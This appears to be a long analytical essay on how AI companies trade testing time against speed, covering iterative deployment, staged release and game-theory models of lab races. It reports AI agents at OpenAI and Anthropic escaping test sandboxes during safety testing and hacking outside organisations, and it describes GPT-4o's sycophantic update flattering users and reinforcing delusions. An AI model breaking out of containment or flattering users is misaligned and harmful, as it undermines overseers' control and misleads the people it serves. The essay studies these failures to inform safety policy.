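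In this breach, the agents escaped during safety testing, not because a product had launched. More weeks of the same tests would have given them more chances to get out. The formula includes testing only as a way to reduce harm, so it omits this risk. A frontier lab also has to take the time to secure its test environment.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI moved too quickly past warning signs. OpenAI reported that agents had already used Artifactory in unexpected ways in May, and that they compromised it in early July, causing an outage. If staff understood either episode at the time, they had good reason to stop and secure the sandbox. After the breach, the company paused parts of its frontier research, including some work on Astra. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September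 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Haste at one company can't be the whole explanation, though. Muncaster reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models also reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations. Either both labs were hurrying or such models are very hard to contain, and quite possibly both.

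Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' lawsuits cite the Hugging Face breach, and that Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Unlike users such as Raine, outsiders never accepted ChatGPT's terms of use, so OpenAI can't accuse them in court of breaking those terms. But they may have to show that the company owed them a duty of care. A woman is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

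### Whether reputation and lawsuits are enough

Defenders of fast shipping can reply that companies already bear much of the harm they cause, because customers leave, the press reports failures and victims sue. In the example, a company that bears half the harm tests for 6.4 weeks, only 1.4 weeks less than society would want. A company can also lose more than the harm it caused, as Cruise arguably did, although part of its loss came from its misleading account of its accident.

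Lost sales and bad publicity can make a company careful even if none of the money reaches the victims. A lab that loses a dollar of business for every dollar of harm it causes has as much reason to test as one that pays full compensation. Any assessment of whether companies take enough care should therefore count these losses as well as legal damages.

OpenAI's response to the July breach fits this reply quite well. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports, and the company accepted research delays and higher monitoring costs. But the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, so it had reasons to act unrelated to Hugging Face. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that the labs had been calling for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them.

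The chatbot cases also give the reply some support. In their suit, the Raines asked for parental controls and age checks (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the family sued, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Publicity and the threat of damages probably contributed to both changes. But the parental controls arrived 16 months after GPT-4o's launch, and ChatGPT's audience kept growing, so new customers more than replaced any who left over the deaths.

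Lovable fits the critics' reply worst. Semafor had already reported the exposed data when the company was valued in 2025, and by August 2026 its valuation had risen more than sevenfold. Lovable might have grown faster with a better security record, but neither its customers nor its investors seem to have punished it much. Most of its customers are not programmers and can't easily judge whether an app is secure, so a good reputation for security may not win it many sales.

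A new company also has less reputation to lose than an established one, so it has less reason to hold back a product. Noam Shazeer, who worked on chatbots at Google before co-founding Character.AI, later said that large companies saw too much brand risk to launch anything fun. His startup had no famous brand to protect. Google's caution may have kept it from taking first place in chatbots, but it also meant that Google was not the first to expose the public to their faults.

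Courts also award damages late, if at all. More than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch, they have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. A founder who thinks the company has only an even chance of surviving until a verdict will count the damages at half their size. If damages are the only cost the founder expects, this halves λ and shortens the testing in the example by another 1.4 weeks.

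## Can shipping fast make a product safer?

In the testing formula, a company can make its product safer only before launch. Many engineers would object that it can also find and fix faults after launch, and that releasing often makes it better at both. If they are right, founders don't have to choose between momentum and safety.

### Small releases are easier to undo

If a team makes 50 changes to its software, each with a 2 percent chance of breaking something, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is faulty. When the team releases them all together, the engineers have to search all 50 for the cause of a fault, and undoing the release removes the good changes too. Releasing the changes one at a time still produces one fault on average, but the engineers know which change caused it and can reverse that one alone. Small releases therefore shorten the time that users are exposed to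 faults, though they don't prevent them.

The best-known evidence for working this way is in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA, now part of Google Cloud, is a research group that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It measures speed by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need an immediate fix and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident.

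Gene Kim, who worked on the surveys that led to DORA, recalls in the report's foreword that in 2013 reliability already seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 and sorted their teams into seven groups. Two of the groups, with about 40 percent of respondents, did well on both speed and stability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

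This shows that a team can be both fast and reliable, but not that speeding up makes a team more reliable. Good automated tests catch faults and also let a team release quickly, so they could explain both the speed and the reliability. Another 15 percent of respondents were on teams that released more slowly but had stable systems, good products and little burnout. DORA's measures also leave out failures that nobody notices, so a release that exposes customers' records for six months counts as successful until someone steps in to fix it.

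### AI made teams faster and less stable

AI coding tools let teams produce more changes whether or not they had good tests, so the tools offer a rough check on what speed does by itself. In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in speed and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. By 2025, people who relied more on AI reported faster releases than similar people who relied on it less, but still more instability.

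A defender of speed could reply that frequent failures matter less if a team repairs them quickly. DORA tested this by checking whether instability did less damage to products and staff where AI adoption was higher, and found no sign that it did. The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't prove that AI caused the failures. But records of actual software work give a similar picture. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million runs of the automated steps that check and release code. A few teams were shipping faster and more reliably, while most were falling behind because they couldn't check and repair code as fast as they wrote it. (CircleCI sells tools for this work.)

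DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, was not surprised that speed improved first. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

In a follow-up, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA calls the extra failures an "instability tax", which it expects to be temporary if companies invest in automated tests and small releases. Judging by DORA's sample figures, a company might choose to accept the extra failures instead. In the example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and the share that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent. Each failure takes four hours to fix, at $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. If the six extra releases are new features, they bring in almost $1 million by DORA's other assumptions. The company is then about $650,000 better off with a less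 reliable product, and the calculation counts harm to users only if it costs the company money.

Spotify strengthened its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases as AI more than doubled the number of code changes it accepted each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology, blames the strain on the pace of change, not the quality of AI-written code. Even on that view, Spotify had to put more work into safeguards to ship faster safely.

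Small releases may not solve the problem of "shaky foundations" that Truell, Cursor's chief executive, warned about. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Truell thinks people can safely ignore the code when they are mocking up a game or a website, but not when they keep building on it. Although a company can easily undo yesterday's change, a bad design decision is hard to undo once a year of later work depends on it.

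### Learning from real use

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems early so that developers and society learn from using them. In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that gradual releases give people and institutions time to understand AI and adapt to it while the stakes are relatively low. He also argued that they give the lab quick feedback, which it can use to correct its mistakes before its systems become more powerful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the company can't predict every problem, and that real use helps it notice subtle ones, such as a change in a model's tone.

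There is good reason to doubt that laboratory tests can replace real use. Developers usually test a change to an AI feature on a fixed set of sample prompts, often with another model grading the answers. They can also run an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), a product manager at Spotify, found that sample prompts can replace an A/B test only under strong assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. In his example, results on the sample prompts explained 60 percent of the variation in results with real users, although noise in the data made it look like 24 percent. Only testing with real users could reveal the remaining 40 percent.

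### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and learned from real use that the update had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered its users and was more likely to confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Because the changes shipped together, no single one was obviously to blame, which is the problem that advocates of small releases warn about.

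OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, so OpenAI did fairly well at noticing the fault and undoing it.

But OpenAI had several chances to find the fault earlier. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its launch checks. Those checks included no test for sycophancy, although researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had published such tests by 2023. A tester could have described an obviously bad plan, claimed to be proud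 of it, and compared the old and new models' replies.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". The company overruled them because its measurements looked good, including an A/B test in which a small group of users liked the new version. This early evidence from real use was misleading because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people like flattery. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

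The company says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could not have learned this from a laboratory test, but it could have learned it from how people were already using the previous version. The faulty update mainly gave the company a strong reason to pay attention.

Much of the harm from which OpenAI learned this lesson fell on users, who had not agreed to bear it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentary argues that this problem existed before the update but became much worse with it. Nobody seems to know how many people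 the update itself harmed. Restoring the old model could not undo any decisions people had already made with the new one's encouragement.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. Both changes make later launches more careful, which is what iterative deployment is meant to do. The company could easily have made them a few weeks earlier.

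### What people lose while they wait

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, argues in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI development will lead to deaths, because AI will prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen profits when AI companies grow quickly, but that doesn't make his argument wrong, since a week of delay harms a patient whom a better diagnostic tool would have helped.

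The testing formula can include these people. In the earlier example, a company that bears a tenth of the harm and loses $1 million a week tests for 3.2 weeks. If a week's delay costs everyone, including users, a total of $10 million, then 3.2 weeks is the best testing time. If it costs them $20 million, the best time is 1.8 weeks, and the company is being too careful. In general, the company tests too little if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits, and too much if its share of the harm is larger.

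Andreessen's side has a serious argument that AI companies may be too cautious, because inventors usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the benefit from their innovations. If an AI company also keeps 2 percent of the benefit but bears 10 percent of the harm, it will be too cautious.

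However, Nordhaus was estimating the full value of innovations over half a century. When a product is delayed by a few weeks, people lose only the difference between it and whatever they use in the meantime. That difference is close to nothing for the twentieth AI scheduling tool, but it could be enormous for the first treatment for a fatal disease, and long testing would then need a strong justification. Most AI products are more like the scheduling tool, since a customer who can't have a new chatbot this month can use last month's or a rival's. But Andreessen was writing about slowing AI as a whole, which would delay the rivals' products too, so people would lose more.

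Adding up dollars also treats one person's gain as making up for another's loss. Saving a minute for each of ten million people is worth a lot in total, but many people would not accept a stranger's death in exchange. Anyone who gives severe harm more weight should test for longer than the formula suggests.

### Harm that a company can't see or undo

These arguments for speed all assume that the company will notice any harm, that few people will suffer before it does, and that it can then repair the damage. If a fault stays hidden, the company has no reason to reverse it, however often it releases updates, and learns nothing about it from real use. The argument about withheld benefits also assumes that mistakes can be reversed, because the harm from an irreversible one may far outweigh the benefit people lose when a release is delayed by a month.

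| What the company releases | Can it see the harm? | Can it limit the harm? | Can it undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new button on a website | Usually within hours | Yes, by showing it to a few visitors | Yes, often within minutes |
| An update to a chatbot | Partly, from conversations and complaints | Yes, by starting with a few users | It can restore the old model, but not reverse what users did |
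| Access to a model that can carry out cyberattacks | Partly, because attackers hide their purpose | Partly, by checking who gets access | It can cut off access, but not recover stolen data |
| Model weights that anyone can download | Rarely, because the model runs on other people's computers | Hardly at all, because people can copy the files | No |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them lets outside researchers find faults that the developer missed. But the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

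A lab keeps more control over a model that it runs on its own servers, because it can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. But the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the lab's customers and may never find out that an AI model was involved, so the lab can't rely on complaints to learn about the harm. Closing a criminal's account also doesn't stop malicious software that the model has already written.

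Many startups can easily meet the conditions at first. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who builds AI startups, considers speed the most important factor in their success. In The Batch's *Hot Tips for Speedy Startups*, he explains that a stand-alone prototype needs little reliability, and little security if it runs in a sandbox. He tests consumer products by asking strangers in public places to try them. A founder who does this can learn within a day whether people want a product, without holding any of their data. The advice stops applying once the prototype becomes a service that holds customers' records. Even a sandbox can fail, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed.

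### Releasing in stages

Staged release is meant to let developers learn from real use while exposing fewer people to harm. The developer decides in advance what result would stop the launch, then gives the product to its own staff or a small group of outsiders and watches what happens. If nothing serious turns up, it admits a larger group and repeats. OpenAI already gave GPT-4o updates to a small number of users first, and after the flattery episode it planned to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers, who would know they were testing, could try some models early.

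The size of the first group of users determines which harms the developer can find. Suppose a chatbot seriously hurts one user in 100,000 each week. If 500 million people get it at once, it will hurt about 5,000 of them in the first week. If the company starts with 10,000 people, it has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one case that week. With 300,000 people, the chance rises to 95 percent, and the company can expect three people to be hurt.

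A staged release therefore prevents nearly all the harm in this example, but only if the first group is large enough and the company recognises the harm when it sees it. If the company hears about only one case in ten, it needs three million users for the same chance of hearing about one, and about 30 of them will be hurt. A larger group wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o as long as OpenAI kept counting approval as success.

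The method can also help with downloadable models, though a released model can't be recalled. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse its text generator GPT-2, so it released a small version in February and three larger ones over the next nine months. It released the largest in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had built and released their own copy of that version, so OpenAI had only limited control over the timing.

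When a model can carry out cyberattacks, who gets access first matters as much as how many people do. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected users first, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's most advanced cyber features. This gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. But organisations that pass a lab's checks don't behave like criminals. If a bank's security team uses the model for months without trouble, the lab learns a lot about whether it is useful and reliable, but very little about what happens when an attacker gets an account.

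## How can one lab's speed make its rivals less careful?

A lab that spends six weeks testing a model gives its rivals six weeks to overtake it. If they do, the lab has a reason to spend less time testing its next model, and its rivals have a reason to do the same. This is a race dynamic, in which each competitor takes less care because it fears losing to the others. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone.

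### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful or both are fast, they split it evenly, but if only one is fast, it takes 80. Haste also raises the chance of a disaster that hurts both labs. The risk is 2 percent if both are careful, 10 percent if one is fast and 20 percent if both are. A disaster costs each lab L. If L is 200, a fast lab with a careful rival can expect 80 − 0.10 × 200 = 60. Its other expected payoffs follow in the same way:

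| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 46 | 0 |
| Lab is fast | 60 | 10 |

The lab does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both hurry and get a payoff of 10 each, although they could have had 46 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A larger L changes the outcome. Against a careful rival, hurrying wins a lab another 30 of the market but adds 8 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if L is below 375. Against a fast rival, it adds 10 points of risk for the same gain, so it is worthwhile only if L is below 300. Both labs therefore hurry if L is below 300. If L is above 375, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If L is between 300 and 375, each does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so one hurries and the other is careful.

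L is only the harm a lab expects to bear itself. Suppose a disaster would do 4,000 of damage in total. A lab that expects to bear 5 percent of it has an L of 200 and hurries, while one that expects to bear 10 percent has an L of 400 and takes care. If both labs bear 5 percent and both switch from care to speed, their combined expected losses from disaster rise by 72, and everyone else's rise by 648.

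Two application startups can fall into the same trap even if each one's accidents hurt only itself. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of a serious data breach if it is careful and a 10 percent chance if it is fast, whatever its competitor does. If a breach would cost less than 375, each does better by being fast. But when both are fast, they split the market evenly, just as they would if both were careful, and breaches are more likely.

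Labs may race even when they expect to lose by it. If L is 280, both labs hurry and each has an expected payoff of −6. A lab that quit would win nothing and, if its rival's haste still carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, would have an expected payoff of −28, so it is better off staying in. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found the same pattern in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Above a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may help explain why some executives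 warn about AI while spending billions on it.

### When a rival's choice changes the answer

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab hurries even if its rival is careful, so the rival's speed isn't what makes it careless. One change to the example produces that effect. Suppose a single fast lab is enough to raise the risk to 20 percent, and a second fast lab adds nothing. With L still at 200, the payoffs become:

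| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 46 | −20 |
| Lab is fast | 40 | 10 |

Now the lab prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, and fast if its rival is fast. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

Once the rival is fast, the risk of disaster is 20 percent whatever the lab does, so the lab's choice affects only its market share. It would hurry even if it stood to lose 2,000 in a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for a race to AGI, in which the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a lab compares waiting with going first. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore keep such a race from starting, but it gives a lab no reason to slow down after its rival has sped up.

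*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a race to build superhuman AI becomes a stag hunt if disaster is likely enough or bad enough. If neither side builds it, both get zero. A side that builds it alone has probability q of causing a disaster and losing D; otherwise, it succeeds and gains W. Building alone is therefore a bad bet if q is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

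Some lab leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt, in which each lab prefers to pause if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather keep going while the others paused. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). But they risked nothing by saying so, since nobody was offering such a pause.

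In a stag hunt, a lab has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. With the payoffs above, care is the better choice only if the lab is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. If L rises to 1,000, the lab needs to be only 17 percent sure. Labs that expect to bear more of the harm can therefore cooperate with much less trust.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI, lists five conditions that help labs cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four cells of the table. Labs are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little if they are careful and others are not, gain little by being the only one to hurry, and lose a lot if everyone hurries. Cooperating here only means keeping up an acceptable level of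 safety work, so the labs can still compete in everything else.

The same paper notes that drug companies also profit from launching early but have not kept lowering their safety standards to compete. It argues that this is because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it, which corresponds to a higher L in the example.

### Racing to the precipice

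There are more than two real labs, and each can cut its testing by a day or by a month. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that allows for both. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

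A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

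s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ equal to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
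|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. In the first column, the danger rises because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

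More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A leading team that can see a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position can't react this way. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leading team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

The directions of these effects are more believable than the percentages, which are not forecasts. The percentages are so high partly because a disaster does a team so little harm in the model. When e is 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than coming second, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to fear one. A lab whose staff thought a disaster might kill them would presumably take more care.

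Later work supports the result about the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and find that each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources also tend to make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous.

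Even a lab with no rivals could hurry because it is impatient for profit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profit, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself.

### Many launches instead of one prize

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race that ends when somebody wins. Frontier labs have so far run something like a series of short races. OpenAI's Astra, for example, led Epoch AI's index for only about nine weeks. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is usually easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can build trust and punish the other for breaking it.

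Suppose the two labs play the original prisoner's dilemma at every launch, with L at 200. Each is careful until it sees the other hurry, and from then on it always hurries. A lab that hurries first gains 14 once, then loses 36 at every later launch. It does better by staying careful if there is at least a 28 percent chance, after each launch, of another one that matters as much. If the rival takes two launches to notice that the lab is hurrying, the chance has to be at least 53 percent.

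Customers might also punish labs that rush. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which unsafe developers may be found out and earn nothing from that round. Suppose rushing doubles a lab's speed, so that against a careful rival it gets two-thirds of a round's benefit instead of half. Ignoring any final prize, rushing then lowers the lab's expected benefit if the chance of being found out is above one in four. But real customers may be more forgiving, as Lovable's growth after its data exposures suggests.

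*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to whether selfish firms can slow down together. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing here means developing no faster than safety research advances.

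A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both always go at full speed can't.

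Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year. The firms would race despite a risk of almost 10 percent a year of losing everything, because racing makes their profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing does. The firms count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

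Secrecy makes pacing harder. A lab can use a new model internally for months before releasing anything, and its rivals may not know. In the middle range, pacing may last only if rivals can see each other's progress soon enough. Otherwise a firm can build a lead in secret and keep it even after its rival starts to race.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so knowing about a close rival can only tempt the leader to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond later, so a firm whose rivals can see its actions has to expect retaliation. Labs that release models every few weeks are more like the firms that can respond. But transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh find that quick detection can tempt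 each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Repetition would also stop helping if one launch could decide the contest. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the first lab to reach that point might gain a lead that nobody can close, and the threat of retaliation at the next launch would matter little. Askell and colleagues say very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once.

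### What people do in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a repeated race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had AI models play the same game, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe opponent, while a safe one earned 1.0. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Players who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk rose the more often they had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

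The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. In the fullest analysis, of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just made one.

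This pattern is statistically strong, but the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be replicated. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

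The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so there was no shared disaster to fear. Players still tended to rush when their opponent rushed, even though the opponent's choice did not reduce their own risk. It is unclear whether a company's board would behave the same way.

### Labs that misjudge the risk or the prize

In all these models, labs know how likely a disaster is. Real labs don't, and underestimating the risk can start a race. Suppose L in the first example is really 400, so that both labs would do better to be careful. If both think every risk is half its true size, they act as though L were 200, and they hurry. Each thinks its expected payoff is 10, but it is really −30, compared with 42 if both had been careful.

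Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI companies might be overconfident because neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company could "defect without intending to". OpenAI's agents later escaped, which shows that a lab can underestimate a risk in its own systems. Labs also disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one has the most reason to hurry. In a stag hunt, the others then follow, even though they think the risk is as high as before.

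Labs may also misjudge how much they would gain by being first. If a fast lab took 65 of the market instead of 80, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with L at 200. The poor record of pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study suggests that labs could easily overrate this advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that companies have less reason to race if the advantage is weak. But two labs that wrongly believe a delay would be fatal will race anyway, so the belief that momentum is everything can help to cause a race even when it is false.

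### Staying in the race to make it safer

Some people at the labs reply that a careful company can't make AI safer by dropping out. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, calls the company's work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

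In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments. He writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too, in a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that when many developers can build AI, the danger depends heavily on how carefully each of them trains, tests and restrains its models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

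The first example gives this argument some support. If a careful lab with a fast rival quits and another fast lab replaces it, the risk of disaster doubles from 10 to 20 percent. But if no lab replaces it, the risk need not rise at all. The careful lab also helps only while it stays careful, and when L is 200, it would gain 10 by hurrying like its rival.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two racing teams that don't know their own or each other's capability face a 50 percent chance of disaster when e and μ both equal 1. Suppose a third team joins and refuses to take any risk. If the other two carry on as before, the newcomer wins only one race in 24, and the chance of disaster falls to 48 percent. If the newcomer competes on the same terms as the others, the chance rises to 67 percent. To do much good, a careful newcomer would have to be much more capable than its rivals or persuade them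 to change.

Critics object that "coming regardless" treats rivals' speed as fixed, when a new competitor is one reason they hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Any lab can also make Anthropic's argument. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, all five will stay in the race, and each will treat the other four as its reason for keeping up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

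Anthropic's defenders can point out that its rivals would keep what they have learned even if it left the race now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious new entrant can make a race safer in some circumstances, and that rivals should slow down if a firm convincingly commits to caution. However, their entrant is a publicly supported project, which doesn't need to win customers. A private lab that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing will find it harder to convince anyone that it would accept falling behind.

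Amodei no longer thinks that having careful labs at the frontier is enough. In the September essay, he writes that investing in risk prevention will not fully address the dangers unless labs also improve their models more slowly.

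## Have AI labs become less careful under competition?

Since 2023, OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it gives safety testers from months to days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks to take account of what rivals do. These frameworks are published rules on which tests and safeguards must be in place before a lab goes ahead with a dangerous model. Several labs have also released models before publishing anything about how they tested them. Competition between the labs increased over the same period, but it may not be the cause. Testing may have become faster, and labs may have found that they couldn't keep promises they made in 2023.

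The most convincing case would be a change that came soon after a rival's launch, that the lab attributed to rivals, and that is hard to explain otherwise. Hardly any change meets all three conditions. A lab's stated reason may also be unreliable, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting to wanting the revenue, and claiming that the tests have improved sounds better than either.

### From months of testing to days

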